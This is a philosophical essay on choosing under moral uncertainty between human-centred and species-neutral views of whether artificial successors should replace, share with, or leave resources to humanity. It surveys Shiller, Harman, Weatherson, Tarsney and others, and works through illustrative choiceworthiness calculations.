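# How to decide between human-centred and species-neutral views of the future when one is unsure which is right

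## The two views and the choice they dispute

Moral views about the long-run future differ on whether humans have to be in it. On a human-centred view, the survival or flourishing of humans is what makes the future good, or counts for far more than that of other beings. On a species-neutral view, equally good lives count equally, whatever kind of being lives them. The disagreement is mostly theoretical unless people can one day make artificial minds that live better than people do and need less to live on. On a species-neutral view, it could then be an improvement for those minds to replace us, while on a human-centred view it would be close to the worst thing that could happen.

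The idea that it might be good for AI to replace humanity is older than current AI. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) names the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994) among its earlier proponents. In 2015 a disagreement over the idea apparently helped to end the friendship between Elon Musk and the Google cofounder Larry Page. According to press reports quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Page called Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk answered that yes, he was pro-human. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the idea of letting AIs succeed humanity as gradually gaining momentum.

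Unlike someone arguing for either view, a person who finds both partly credible may have to choose without ever finding out which is right.

### The argument for replacement

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller starts from a claim most people accept, that it is wrong to make ourselves a little better off by doing far greater harm to future generations, even if the choice changes who those future people will be. In his example of global warming, the people who later suffer from it would not have existed without the policies that caused it. Those policies therefore leave none of them worse off than they would otherwise have been, but the policies still seem wrong. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, which says that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when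 we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if doing so affects who they are.

There are two reasons to think that a ban on harming brings a duty to benefit with it. When a choice determines who will exist, it does not raise or lower any particular person's well-being, so "do not lower well-being" can only mean "do not pick the worse-off population", which is hard to distinguish from "pick the better-off one". Shiller also points out that most policies with large effects on the far future will do some harm along with the good. If the good did not count against the harm, we could hardly do anything.

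The rest of the argument assumes that people will be able to build minds with any morally relevant trait they like, including consciousness and the capacity to fall in love. It also assumes that they can comparatively easily leave out the ageing, cruelty and unfulfillable desires that evolution left in us. On these assumptions, finite land, energy and raw materials would support far better lives if artificial creatures had them. Shiller concludes that the decent thing for us to do as a species is to replace ourselves. He rules out force and killing. Humanity would end by generational replacement, or by each generation being much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether we have a duty to do any of this.

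One objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller thinks that starting from scratch will probably be easier than repairing a body nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space. *Eigenism* (2026), which argues against what it calls "the temptation of replacement", objects that mass replication of interchangeable minds adds relatively little value to a community. Shiller grants that a world of identical creatures would lack something, but says designed minds could vary far more than humans do. He adds that if the human species is valuable in itself, a token number of people in small communities would be enough to preserve that value.

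Shiller acknowledges that a reader who can't accept the conclusion has reason to reject a premise. He lists the natural candidates: that we can make artificial minds and know that we have done so, that something else could replace what is valuable in us, and that we owe much to future generations. People who hold a human-centred view reject the second.

### The argument for keeping humanity

Nina Panickssery, in *why i am not a successionist*, rejects successionism without offering a theory of value that puts biological humans first, which she agrees would be hard to justify. She opposes it because she prefers her own kind, much as people prefer their families. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier strangers, and she sees no reason to treat the species differently. She would accept very gradual improvement in which each generation comes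 from the last and endorses the next, and if extinction were nearly inevitable she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor. But she rejects choosing a successor because it is better. Panickssery calls her preference hardwired, and a commenter on her essay replied that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to sideline it. That seems a fair objection to using biology as a justification. It is a weaker objection to the family comparison, since most people endorse their partiality to their families after thinking about it.

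A human-centred view can also rest on the value of humanity itself, as Mogensen (2023) explains in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. For example, someone who loves a particular painting does not want it painted over with a slightly better one. Johann Frick applies the same attitude to humanity, which he thinks is valuable in itself because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. This would explain why people commonly want humanity to continue indefinitely, yet few want as many humans as possible to be alive at any one time. Mogensen has two doubts about this argument. The first is that humans are also capable of profound evil, and Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind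 would no longer be a special tragedy. The second is that anyone who wants to conserve existing valuable things must also consider the species and ecosystems that humans are destroying.

### Doubt about which view is right

Philosophers call doubt about which moral view is right "moral uncertainty", to distinguish it from doubt about the facts. For example, whether an artificial mind feels anything is a very hard question of fact. But someone could know everything about how the mind works and still be unsure whether its happiness matters as much as an equal amount of human happiness, which is a moral question.

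A person's credence in a claim is the probability she gives to its being true. If her credence in the human-centred view is p, her credence in the species-neutral view is 1 − p. This is a simplification, because a real person would also give some credence to other views, but two are enough to produce the difficulty.

To choose, she needs to know how much is at stake according to each view, as well as her credence in it. Choiceworthiness is a number for how strongly a moral view favours an option, and the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. If a view gives three options 0, 9 and 10, the middle one is nearly as good as the best, but if it gives them 0, 1 and 10, the middle one is nearly as bad as the worst. According to Mogensen, the dominant approach among philosophers who think moral uncertainty matters is to average these numbers across views, weighting each by credence,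 and to choose the option with the highest average. This is called maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) is a book-length treatment of the subject.

A human-centred view may not be able to supply such numbers. Cohen thought his conservatism incompatible with maximising anything, since it favours keeping a valuable thing over getting a more valuable one. Mogensen replies that this does not follow, because we can rank whole futures partly by how long valuable things last, and the future that keeps humanity can then rank highest.

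### Whether moral doubt should affect the choice

People let small chances guide them when they are unsure about facts. A driver should slow down at a blind corner even though the road beyond it is probably empty, because hitting someone would be so much worse than losing a few seconds. A January 2012 post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics applies this reasoning to morals. Someone may think that killing animals for food is probably permissible, but she still ought not to do it, because if she is mistaken she is doing something comparable to murder, and there is no comparable moral gain if she is right. By the same reasoning, a person with 80 per cent credence in the species-neutral view who chose replacement would be taking a one-in-five chance of ending what makes the future good.

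Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, rejects this line of thought, which she calls Uncertaintism. In her example, Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is the cure, but it turns out to be poison. Objectively, Anne should not have given it to him, but given what she believed, she did what she subjectively should, and for that reason she is not to blame. If moral beliefs affected what a person subjectively should do in the same way, someone who acted on a terrible moral view they were certain of would be as blameless as Anne. Harman holds that this person would not be blameless, and concludes that moral beliefs do not work in the same way.

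In place of Uncertaintism Harman proposes Actualism. What a person should do depends on what she believes about the non-moral facts and on which moral view is actually true. How much credence she gives to the various moral views is usually irrelevant. Harman tests this on several people who are each 90 per cent sure of one thing and 10 per cent sure of another:

- Barbara has promised to practise at a shooting range and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is moving about behind the targets. She should not shoot. Her doubt is about a fact, and it counts.
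- Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to some speeches he gives 10 per cent credence to the claim that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, Uncertaintism implies that he should break his promise. Harman says he should teach her, and that his daughter could reasonably resent him if he refused.
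- Bernard, a slaveholder in the early 1800s, is 90 per cent sure that he ought to beat his slaves when they disobey. He should not, and here both theories agree. For Harman the reason is that beating captive people is wrong, and Bernard's 10 per cent of doubt has nothing to do with it.

Harman acknowledges that her premise about blame is controversial and that she does not try to establish it. Bob's case is the hard one for her opponents.

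In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) attacks the analogy itself. Carla, baking for a fundraiser, is nearly certain that an unmarked bottle holds sweetener, but it might hold arsenic. Suppose Martha is nearly certain, and correctly so, that eating steak is permissible. Carla would do something seriously wrong by using the bottle, but Weatherson argues that Martha does nothing wrong by eating the steak. He also shows that the simplest rule for condemning her, that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible, defeats itself. Suppose Martha is certain of this rule and certain that eating vegetables is permissible, but only almost certain that eating steak is. The rule then implies that eating steak is wrong for her, so she ought to be certain that it is wrong. This contradicts her near-certainty that it is permissible, so nobody who believes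 the rule can coherently be unsure about eating meat.

More careful rules avoid that problem, for instance by separating what is wrong from what is irrational to risk. Weatherson objects to the motive these rules would require rather than trying to refute them one at a time. A person who gave up steak only in case eating it is wrong would want to avoid wrongdoing as such, and would have no direct concern for cows. Weatherson follows Michael Smith in calling this moral fetishism.

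The philosopher Andrew Sepielli has answered both critics. Against Weatherson, Sepielli (2016) denies that hedging has to involve this motive, denies that the motive is bad, and adds that the quality of someone's motives doesn't decide the question. The last point looks right, since a man who pulls a child out of a river for the reward money has still done what he should. *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons* defends hedging differently, arguing that some moral reasons suit people who fall short of the ideal, and that someone who hedges can be responding to those reasons.

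In response to Harman, Sepielli's chapter *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* replaces credences with epistemic probabilities, meaning how likely the moral views are on a person's evidence, whatever she believes. A fanatic's certainty then no longer excuses her, provided her evidence never supported it. This plausibly deals with Bob as well, if the speeches gave him no good reason to move even 10 per cent of the way. It leaves the more modest claim that a person who can't tell which view is true still has a best try at doing what she has objective reason to do, which depends partly on the probabilities.

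That reply is good enough to work with on the question of replacement, though it won't satisfy everyone. Harman's strongest examples depend heavily on moral views that almost any reader finds plainly false, which isn't true of either view of the future. Weatherson's target is also narrower than it first appears. He has in mind choices where one option is known to be morally safe, and he remarks that public policy rarely offers such an option. Humanity's future doesn't offer one either, since replacing us might destroy what matters most, and keeping everything for ourselves might prevent an enormous number of better lives. Actualism may be true, but it implies only that the person should replace humanity if the species-neutral view is right and keep humanity if the human-centred view is right, which she already knew. Harman could answer that moral requirements need not be usable by the people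 they bind. But the person still has to do something, and some ways of choosing without knowing which view is right are surely better than others. From here on, "credence" means a credence that fits the person's evidence, in line with Sepielli's repair.

### Replace, Share and Keep

One invented case makes the choice definite enough to calculate with. Suppose that people have learned to make artificial successors and must settle who will have the resources that civilisation can ever reach, which the case puts at 20 billion galaxies. There are three options:

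- Replace: successors get everything and humanity comes to an end.
- Share: humans keep one part in a billion, about 20 galaxies, and successors get the rest. Nick Bostrom has floated a division of this kind, with one galaxy for humans.
- Keep: humans get everything.

Under Replace, humanity ends by voluntary childlessness, much as Shiller imagines. Everyone now alive lives out a full life, and nobody kills or coerces anyone, so the wrongness of killing can't decide the matter. The successors are conscious, have good lives, and use resources far better than humans do. Because these facts are stipulated, only the moral doubt remains. Stipulating consciousness removes a large real-world doubt. Erler argues that without consciousness it is unclear whether the successors' existence would have significant value, while Mogensen, interviewed by Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, suggested that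 a being with desires might matter morally even if it experienced nothing.

Under each view, the worst of the three options scores 0 and the best scores 1. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

| Option | Human share of resources | Human-centred view | Species-neutral view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share | 10⁻⁹ (about 20 galaxies) | 10/11, or about 0.91 | 1 − 10⁻⁹ |
| Keep | 1 | 1 | 0 |

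Keep scores 0 on the species-neutral view only because the other two options are better. Under Keep, humans could still fill 20 billion galaxies with happy lives, which would be a splendid outcome on that view.

The species-neutral scores come from a value proportional to resources. Let x be the human share, and suppose the whole stock of resources would produce value b in human hands and a larger value a in the hands of successors. The total is then bx + a(1 − x). Subtracting b, the value of Keep, and dividing by a − b, the gap between Replace and Keep, puts this total on a scale from 0 to 1 and leaves 1 − x. The successors' efficiency does not affect this score, but it does affect how much a full point is worth, which is a − b.

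The human-centred scores follow a curve that rises steeply and then flattens:

h(x) = x/(x + s), with s = 10⁻¹⁰.

The constant s is the share of resources at which humans have half of all the value they could have, which in this case is two galaxies. If humans have g galaxies, the score is therefore g/(g + 2). One galaxy gives 1/3, 20 give 10/11, and 200 give about 0.99. All 20 billion give a score so close to 1 that the table rounds it to 1. Value of this kind is bounded, because it approaches a maximum that extra resources cannot raise.

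The shape of the curve is a choice that can change the scores a great deal. The shape chosen here fits the attitude Frick describes, of wanting humanity to continue without wanting as many humans as possible, and Shiller's remark that a token number of humans would preserve whatever is valuable in the species. But someone could hold a human-centred view on which every further galaxy of human life counts as much as the last. Share would then score 10⁻⁹, hardly better than extinction.

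Given this curve, both views rank Share second, and much closer to the top option than to the bottom one. Moving from Replace to Share lowers the species-neutral score by a billionth of a point and raises the human-centred score by 10/11 of a point. Moving from Keep to Share lowers the human-centred score by 1/11 of a point and raises the species-neutral score by almost a full point. But the two scales have no common unit, so the table does not show whether that loss of 1/11 is larger or smaller than the gain.

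## Describing each view before weighing it

The score of 10/11 for Share came from one idea of why humanity matters, and other people who put humans first would score Share quite differently. So even if someone sets her credences very carefully, her earlier decision about how to describe "the human-centred view" could mostly determine the result.

### Four ways of putting humans first

The curve fits the view that humanity's survival is valuable in itself, up to a ceiling. Fanciullo explains the idea behind this view, which comes from Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017), by comparing humanity with natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. On this view, we don't need 20 billion galaxies of people any more than we need 20 billion Grand Canyons.

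A person who holds the ceiling view has to say what humanity is. According to *‘Humanity’*, most people on reflection treat it more like a corporate body that outlasts its members than as all the humans now living. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but with billions of computer-run minds, originally scanned from human brains and still much like us. Many people would judge that very differently from ordinary extinction. He suggests that someone who wants to conserve what exists will define humanity by its likeness to present people, while someone who cares about the values that govern the future might accept very alien descendants if they became alien for the right reasons. On the looser definition, some successors would count as human, so Replace would not end humanity. The running case rules this out by stipulating that humanity ends under Replace.

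On the linear view, only human welfare counts, and each galaxy of human welfare counts equally, so Share scores 10⁻⁹. Reaching half the maximum score would take 10 billion galaxies of human welfare.

A milder version of the human-centred view counts successors' welfare but gives human welfare w times as much weight. In the notation used earlier, where the full stock of resources produces b in human hands and a in successors' hands, the total is wbx + a(1 − x). This is highest at Keep if w is greater than a/b and highest at Replace if w is smaller. If successors get a thousand times as much welfare out of the same resources, a person who gives human welfare a hundred times as much weight should still favour Replace, as the species-neutral view does, even though she thinks of herself as putting humans first. Appealing to moral status might not help her. Mogensen notes that many philosophers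 think some beings have a higher moral status than others, but if status depends on mental capacities, the successors might rank above us.

A weaker position is that people may favour their own kind but need not. Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial, coming from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, and that impartial reasons will probably come to favour hastening its end. Someone could accept this and add that people are entitled to act on their attachments, which would make all three options permissible. This gives the options no scores, since being permitted to choose Keep doesn't make Keep better than Replace.

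Finally, displacing humans might breach a constraint, a limit on what people may do even to get a better result. Replace breaches it and Keep does not. Whether Share does depends on what the constraint protects. If it protects only humans' existence, Share satisfies it completely, whether humans keep one galaxy or 20. If it protects their inheritance, Share takes away all but a billionth of that and is nearly as bad as Replace. Either kind of constraint is awkward to defend in the running case, because constraints usually protect particular people, and under Replace nobody kills or coerces anyone. A defender would have to argue that humanity itself can be wronged, or that living people hold its future in trust.

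| Human-centred view | Replace | Share | Keep | Does a small share satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's continuing has value, up to a ceiling | 0 | 0.91 | 1 | Nearly |
| Only human welfare counts, linearly | 0 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | No |
| People may favour their own kind | permitted | permitted | permitted | Yes, as anything would |
| Ending humanity breaches a constraint | 0 | 1 | 1 | Completely |

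A breach of the constraint is scored as one very bad thing among others. An absolute constraint outweighs everything, so it cannot be placed on this scale. Even if the constraint is not absolute, moving from Keep to Share does not lower the score for someone who accepts it, but it lowers the score by 1/11 of a point on the ceiling view and by almost a full point on the linear view.

### When one view permits what the other forbids

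Suppose Keep is permissible but not required on the human-centred view, and wrong on the species-neutral view. Replace is then certainly permissible and may be required. A person who wants to be sure of doing nothing wrong seems bound to choose Replace, even if she is 99 per cent confident that Keep is permissible.

This kind of reasoning is hard to resist in some cases. In *Supererogation, Suberogation, and Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, Sung imagines a woman and a chimpanzee with the same fatal illness, and one vial of a drug. Half the vial would cure the woman as completely as the whole, and the other half would cure the chimpanzee. Anyone unsure whether the chimpanzee matters morally should split the vial. But the woman loses nothing if the drug is shared, so her case differs from Replace, under which humanity would lose everything.

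*Rejecting Supererogationism* (Tarsney 2018) extends the argument to choices that require a sacrifice. Someone can spend $500 on a television or give it to the charity GiveDirectly. She is sure that giving is either required or supererogatory (good but beyond duty), but she doesn't know which. Tarsney argues that she is rationally required to give, however likely it is that giving is optional, because giving is the better choice if it is required and no worse if it isn't.

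"No worse" has to mean better or equal here. It isn't enough that the relaxed view doesn't rank the television higher, because the two options might be impossible to compare on that view. Tarsney uses an example from MacAskill to show the problem with the weaker reading. Suppose there are three options, O, P and Q, and three moral views. The first view ranks O above P, the second ranks P above Q, and the third ranks Q above O. On each view, the remaining option can't be compared with the other two. Someone who always followed whichever view ranked the pair in question would choose O over P, P over Q and Q over O, and so would never settle on an option.

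So the argument favours Replace only if, on the permission view, Replace is at least as choiceworthy as Keep once people have counted reasons of every kind, including their attachments. Tarsney thinks ordinary charity passes this test, since we admire someone who gives away 5 per cent of her pay and don't think her foolish. He accepts that extreme self-denial can fail it, such as that of Ned Flanders from *The Simpsons*, who gives a stranger his best suit and promises to give up his bed if the man ever wants it. Ending one's own species to make room for strangers looks more like Flanders's self-denial than like giving away 5 per cent of one's pay. If attachment to humanity gives people reasons, as Handfield supposes, Keep may be what they have most reason to choose even though morality would permit either.

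The two options might also be on a par, the philosopher Ruth Chang's term for options that are not equal even though neither is better. Tarsney's argument doesn't work for such options. He denies that charity is an example, because we admire the generous donor and have no matching admiration for her colleague who gives the bare minimum. With humanity's future, people seem to admire choices on both sides. Plenty of them would admire someone who stood by humanity and be appalled by someone who gave its future away, which makes parity a good deal more plausible here than in the charity case.

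Another view denies that people must do what is rationally best. *The Rationally Supererogatory* argues that some actions go beyond rational duty. Tarsney concedes that someone with more than half her credence in a similar view, which lets people do less than they have most reason to do, has grounds for disbelieving his principle. He can answer her only by claiming that the principle binds people who don't believe it. He prefers to understand a permission as a power to set certain reasons aside, in which case his argument still works. If the strict view is true, people have no such power, so anyone who sets the successors' interests aside may be ignoring reasons that still apply to her.

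Sung objects to how much MEC can demand. Suppose you could save two people from a burning building only by dying yourself, and you are nearly certain that doing so is optional. If MEC counts only moral reasons, a small credence in utilitarianism is enough to make the sacrifice compulsory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that you should also count your own interest in staying alive. Sung answers that if this interest is strong enough to excuse you, staying outside scores highest, so MEC forbids you to go in and the sacrifice is still not optional.

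Sung's solution, Discretionary MEC, lets people give their own interests any weight from zero up to a maximum, and permits any option that is best at some weight in that range. This seems right for the burning building but is less convincing for the future of humanity, because Sung bases the discretion on people's authority over their own interests, and whoever chooses between Keep and Replace is mostly deciding about other people's interests.

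The push towards the stricter view also doesn't depend on how much better one option is. Replace beats Share by a billionth of a point on the species-neutral view, and if the human-centred view is only a permission, humanity ought to give up its 20 galaxies and its existence for that billionth. The push can also count against Replace. Shiller leaves open whether we have a duty to replace ourselves, so someone could hold that we may make way for better successors but need not. If that person's other view is that displacing humans breaches a constraint, the wish to be sure of doing nothing wrong rules out Replace. The result therefore depends on which view the person happened to phrase as a permission. Someone who sees her attachment to humanity as a reason for Keep, and not just an excuse for it, should describe a view on which Keep is better and score it accordingly.

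### Species-neutral views with and without a ceiling

The species-neutral scores assumed that value is proportional to resources. Suppose instead that welfare of every kind has a ceiling, with the same curve as before, and that the welfare humans would get from two galaxies is worth half the maximum. Under Keep, 20 billion galaxies of happy humans would then come within about one ten-billionth of the ceiling, and successors could add no more than that remainder. Replace would still be best and Keep worst, so they would still score 1 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the difference in value between them would be tiny, so someone who held this view would have little reason to object to humans keeping everything.

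In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill examine whether an impartial view can put a ceiling on the value of a future. They see why people want one. Without a ceiling, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is more valuable than a guarantee of what they call common-sense utopia, a flourishing society confined to our solar system.

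The most natural ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite, so it very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations. We can add only a tiny amount to that enormous total, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a tiny interval. If the existing value is, say, a million times the most we could add, the curve's slope changes by only about two parts in a million between our first galaxy and our last. Each galaxy then counts for practically as much as the one before, so the view behaves like a linear one. The argument doesn't affect the human-centred ceiling view, because alien civilisations don't count towards its total.

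An impartial view could instead put the ceiling on the difference our civilisation makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that someone with this view can prefer a gamble that has no better chance than the alternative of reaching any level of total value, and a worse chance of reaching some. This violates what economists call stochastic dominance, and it is a strange preference for anyone who wants the universe to go well. The ceiling must also be fairly low, or the view will again be linear across all the resources we could reach.

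Their other objections concern how good and bad things combine. Someone might put separate limits on the value of the good things and the disvalue of the bad things and then add the results. If one star system's worth of good is enough to get halfway to the upper limit, and the two limits are symmetrical, then one star system's worth of suffering takes the future halfway to the lower limit, even in a civilisation spread over 10²² stars. The future as a whole then has less than half the maximum possible value. This makes the view very hard to satisfy, but it doesn't show that the view is false. If the view is right, the choice between humans and successors would depend less on who was happier than on who would come closer to eliminating suffering.

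The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good first and apply the ceiling to what is left. Suppose N good things balance one bad thing. A million galaxies of bad and N million galaxies of good then cancel out, leaving a future no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that whole future mostly great, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find hard to believe. They add that if the value of bad outcomes has no lower limit, or a very low one, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, and the view may favour extinction.

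They conclude that most plausible views are either approximately linear or very hard to satisfy, but they also find that the choice of method for putting linear and bounded views on one scale can change which option ranks best. Their argument against limits on the value of our own contribution is strong but not decisive, because every theory in this area has consequences that somebody finds incredible. The argument is strong enough to justify using a linear species-neutral view as the main one in the running case.

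MacAskill has since proposed a view with a different kind of ceiling in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which grew out of work with Tarsney. *The saturation view some responses* explains that, on this view, a life adds less value the more lives like it already exist, and as near-duplicates multiply, their combined value approaches a limit. This could make Share the best of the three options even for someone with no special loyalty to humans. If human lives differ enough from the successors' lives, 20 galaxies of people might add more value than 20 more galaxies of successors like the rest.

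### If the successors might not be conscious

So far we have assumed that the successors are conscious. Suppose now that they are conscious with probability c, and that on the species-neutral view a life without consciousness is worth nothing. This uncertainty is about a fact, so it affects the expected value of the options but not a person's credence in the species-neutral view.

Let k, the stakes ratio, be the difference between the best and worst options on the species-neutral view divided by the corresponding difference on the human-centred view, with both differences measured on one scale. As a rule of thumb, doubt about the facts multiplies this ratio by a factor c, which is less than 1. If k is 1,000 and c is 0.1, the ratio falls to about 100.

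The rule works only if successors use resources far better than humans do. Replace is now worth ca in expectation, while Keep is still worth b because nobody doubts that humans are conscious. The difference between them therefore falls from a − b to ca − b. With c at 0.1, if a is a thousand times b, the difference falls from 999b to 99b, or to about a tenth. But if a is only five times b, it falls from 4b to −0.5b, and Keep becomes the better option even on the species-neutral view. This happens whenever c is less than b/a.

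Doubt about consciousness matters even more if value has a ceiling. On the bounded species-neutral view described earlier, with c at 0.1, Replace gets about 0.1 of the maximum, because there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody will be left to enjoy anything. Share gets about 0.92, because the 20 human galaxies are worth 10/11 if the successors feel nothing. Keep gets almost exactly 1. A person with no preference for humans therefore ranks the options in the same order as the human-centred ceiling view, with nearly the same gaps between them.

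It is hard to keep c purely factual. In the interview that Qureshi and Wiblin published, Mogensen described a creature fixed to the sea floor whose only experience is a faint brightness now and then. He doubts that its consciousness gives it any claim on us. He also thinks autonomy, roughly the capacity to direct one's life by rational reflection, might matter morally in a being that nothing could benefit or harm. The calculation therefore needs the probability that successors have whatever matters morally. Suppose successors certainly have desires and there is a 10 per cent chance that they are conscious. Someone who gives 20 per cent credence to the claim that desires are enough without consciousness should use 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.28, and nearly two-thirds of that figure comes from her moral opinion.

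There may be no fact to be unsure about. Mogensen imagines someone who looks out every morning at a distant shape on a mountainside and thinks, "It's one of those again." The shapes have always been deer, but one day a robot deer walks past. There may be no answer to whether the robot is "one of those", because the person never settled what the phrase covered. Our concepts of our own experiences may be just as unsettled when we apply them to machines. If so, no scientific discovery would move c to 0 or 1, and people would have to decide how much such minds matter without that evidence.

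### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count the same doubt twice. Suppose a person has 50 per cent credence in the species-neutral view and k is 1,000. Because the successors may feel nothing, she correctly reduces the stakes ratio to 100. If she then also cuts her credence to 5 per cent for the same reason, she multiplies 100 by 0.05 instead of 0.5, which gives the species-neutral view a tenth of the weight it should have. She can check her credence by asking how plausible she would find the view if she were certain that the successors were conscious.

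Using a similar intuition twice isn't always an error. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord say that people who already have less credence in demanding moral theories are "double-counting" if they also reject MEC for being demanding. Sung replies that what morality requires and what someone ought to do when unsure of it are different questions, and people have intuitions about both. Sung's reply seems right, but it doesn't help the person in the example, who has used the same doubt about machines both times.

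People can also mistake a bias for a credence. Cohen himself calls his conservatism a bias, but that bias is the view itself, and a person still has to ask how likely the view is to be correct. Her strong wish for humanity to survive does not answer that question. The wish might be evidence that humanity is valuable, or it might only reflect the fact that she is human. One test is whether an intelligent outsider with no attachment to humans could find the view plausible. An outsider could well agree that every species may favour its own, or that old and remarkable things deserve to last. The same test applies to someone whose confidence in the species-neutral view comes mainly from her excitement about building new minds.

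The last error comes from making lists like the one in this section. Suppose someone begins with 50 per cent credence in each side, then distinguishes four human-centred views and gives 20 per cent to each of them and 20 per cent to the species-neutral view. She has raised her credence in the human-centred side to 80 per cent without learning anything. She must instead divide the original 50 per cent among the four views. How she divides it still matters a great deal. If 60 per cent of that credence goes to the ceiling view, 20 per cent to the linear view and 20 per cent to the constraint against ending humanity, and all of them have equal amounts at stake, Share's average score on the human-centred side is about 0.75. It was 0.91 when the ceiling view was the only human-centred view considered.

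## Following the likelier view, or weighing likelihood against stakes

The simplest way to choose between two views is to follow the one in which one has more credence, a rule philosophers call "my favourite theory". A similar rule, "my favourite option", is to choose the option most likely to be permissible, adding up one's credence in all the views that permit it. The running case has only two views, each with a single best option, so both rules lead to Keep if p is above one half and Replace if it is below.

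With more views, the rules can conflict. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) describe Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She finds four moral views credible. Three are forms of utilitarianism, which says the right option is the one that produces the most welfare, but they differ over whose welfare counts. The fourth is a flat ban on eating pork.

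| | Only human welfare counts (40%) | Pigs count too, clams don't (30%) | All animals count (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permissible | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Linguine with clams | wrong | permissible | wrong | permissible |
| Lentil curry | wrong | wrong | permissible | permissible |

Under "my favourite theory", Kira should follow the view she finds most likely. That is the human-only view, so she should order the pie, even though she is 60 per cent sure that ordering it is wrong. Under "my favourite option", she should order the dish most likely to be permissible. That is the linguine, at 50 per cent, against 40 per cent for the pie and 30 per cent for the curry.

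### Splitting the favourite

What my favourite theory recommends depends on how finely a person divides views. In an example from Newberry and Ord, someone has 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 10 per cent in egoism, the view that people ought to do whatever is best for themselves. If she splits her credence in utilitarianism equally among ten varieties, each has 9 per cent and egoism becomes her favourite. She may then have to do something she is 90 per cent sure is wrong, even when she could do something she is 90 per cent sure is permissible.

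The same thing can happen with humanity's future. Suppose a person has 60 per cent credence in the human-centred side and 40 per cent in the species-neutral view, so she chooses Keep. She then thinks harder about why humanity matters and divides the 60 per cent into 36 for the ceiling view, 12 for the linear view and 12 for the constraint against ending humanity. The species-neutral view is now her favourite, at 40 per cent, so following it means choosing Replace. She would switch only because she had described her reasons for keeping humanity more carefully, even though none of her human-centred views ranks anything above Keep. If she then split the species-neutral view into versions with and without a ceiling, at 20 per cent each, she would have to switch back to Keep.

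The "my favourite option" rule does not have this problem, because Keep has a 60 per cent chance of being permissible however she divides that 60 per cent.

### The defence of my favourite theory

*In Defence of My Favourite Theory*, a 2014 paper by the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, defends the rule of following the likelier view. Much of the rule's appeal is that it never requires anyone to compare the stakes across views. There isn't usually a common scale for comparing what is at stake on different moral theories. If no such scale exists, it makes no sense to object that the rule gives too little weight to the view with more at stake.

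They also argued that the rule is safe from value pumps, in which someone pays for one swap after another and ends up where she started. My favourite option is not safe from them. Suppose a person gives a third of her credence to each of three views. The first ranks the options Replace, Share, Keep. The second ranks them Share, Keep, Replace. On the third, it would be more degrading for humanity to survive as a tiny remnant than to die out, so the order is Keep, Replace, Share. If she has Keep, two of the three views favour swapping it for Share. Two also favour swapping Share for Replace, and two favour swapping Replace for Keep. She could pay a little for each swap and get back to Keep with less money. Someone who always follows one view avoids this, as long as that view's own ranking isn't circular.

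To deal with splitting, Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two views as versions of the same view only if the person is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. This makes the count definite, but it divides views very finely. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 98 per cent in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She isn't sure how much more they matter, so her 98 per cent is split among 98 versions with 1 per cent each. All 98 agree about the choice in front of her, but they count as separate views because they disagree about a few rare cases. Tracy must therefore follow utilitarianism, even though she is almost certain it is false.

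Gustafsson later answered that anyone who finds this absurd is relying on one of two ideas. One is that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, which is my favourite option again and is still vulnerable to value pumps. The other is that the prioritarian versions naturally belong together, in which case there must be some non-arbitrary way of grouping views, and my favourite theory could use it. This reply doesn't settle how the person choosing humanity's future should group her views. Under the 2014 rule for counting, her three human-centred views are separate because they would rank some gambles differently, so she should still choose Replace.

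In its simple form, my favourite theory lets a person do anything her favourite view permits, even if one permitted option might be wrong and another certainly isn't. To repair this, Gustafsson and Torpman say she should follow the next most credible view when her favourite permits every option. Suppose someone has 60 per cent credence that people may favour their own kind but need not, and 40 per cent in the species-neutral view. Her favourite view permits all three options, so, oddly, she should follow the species-neutral view and choose Replace.

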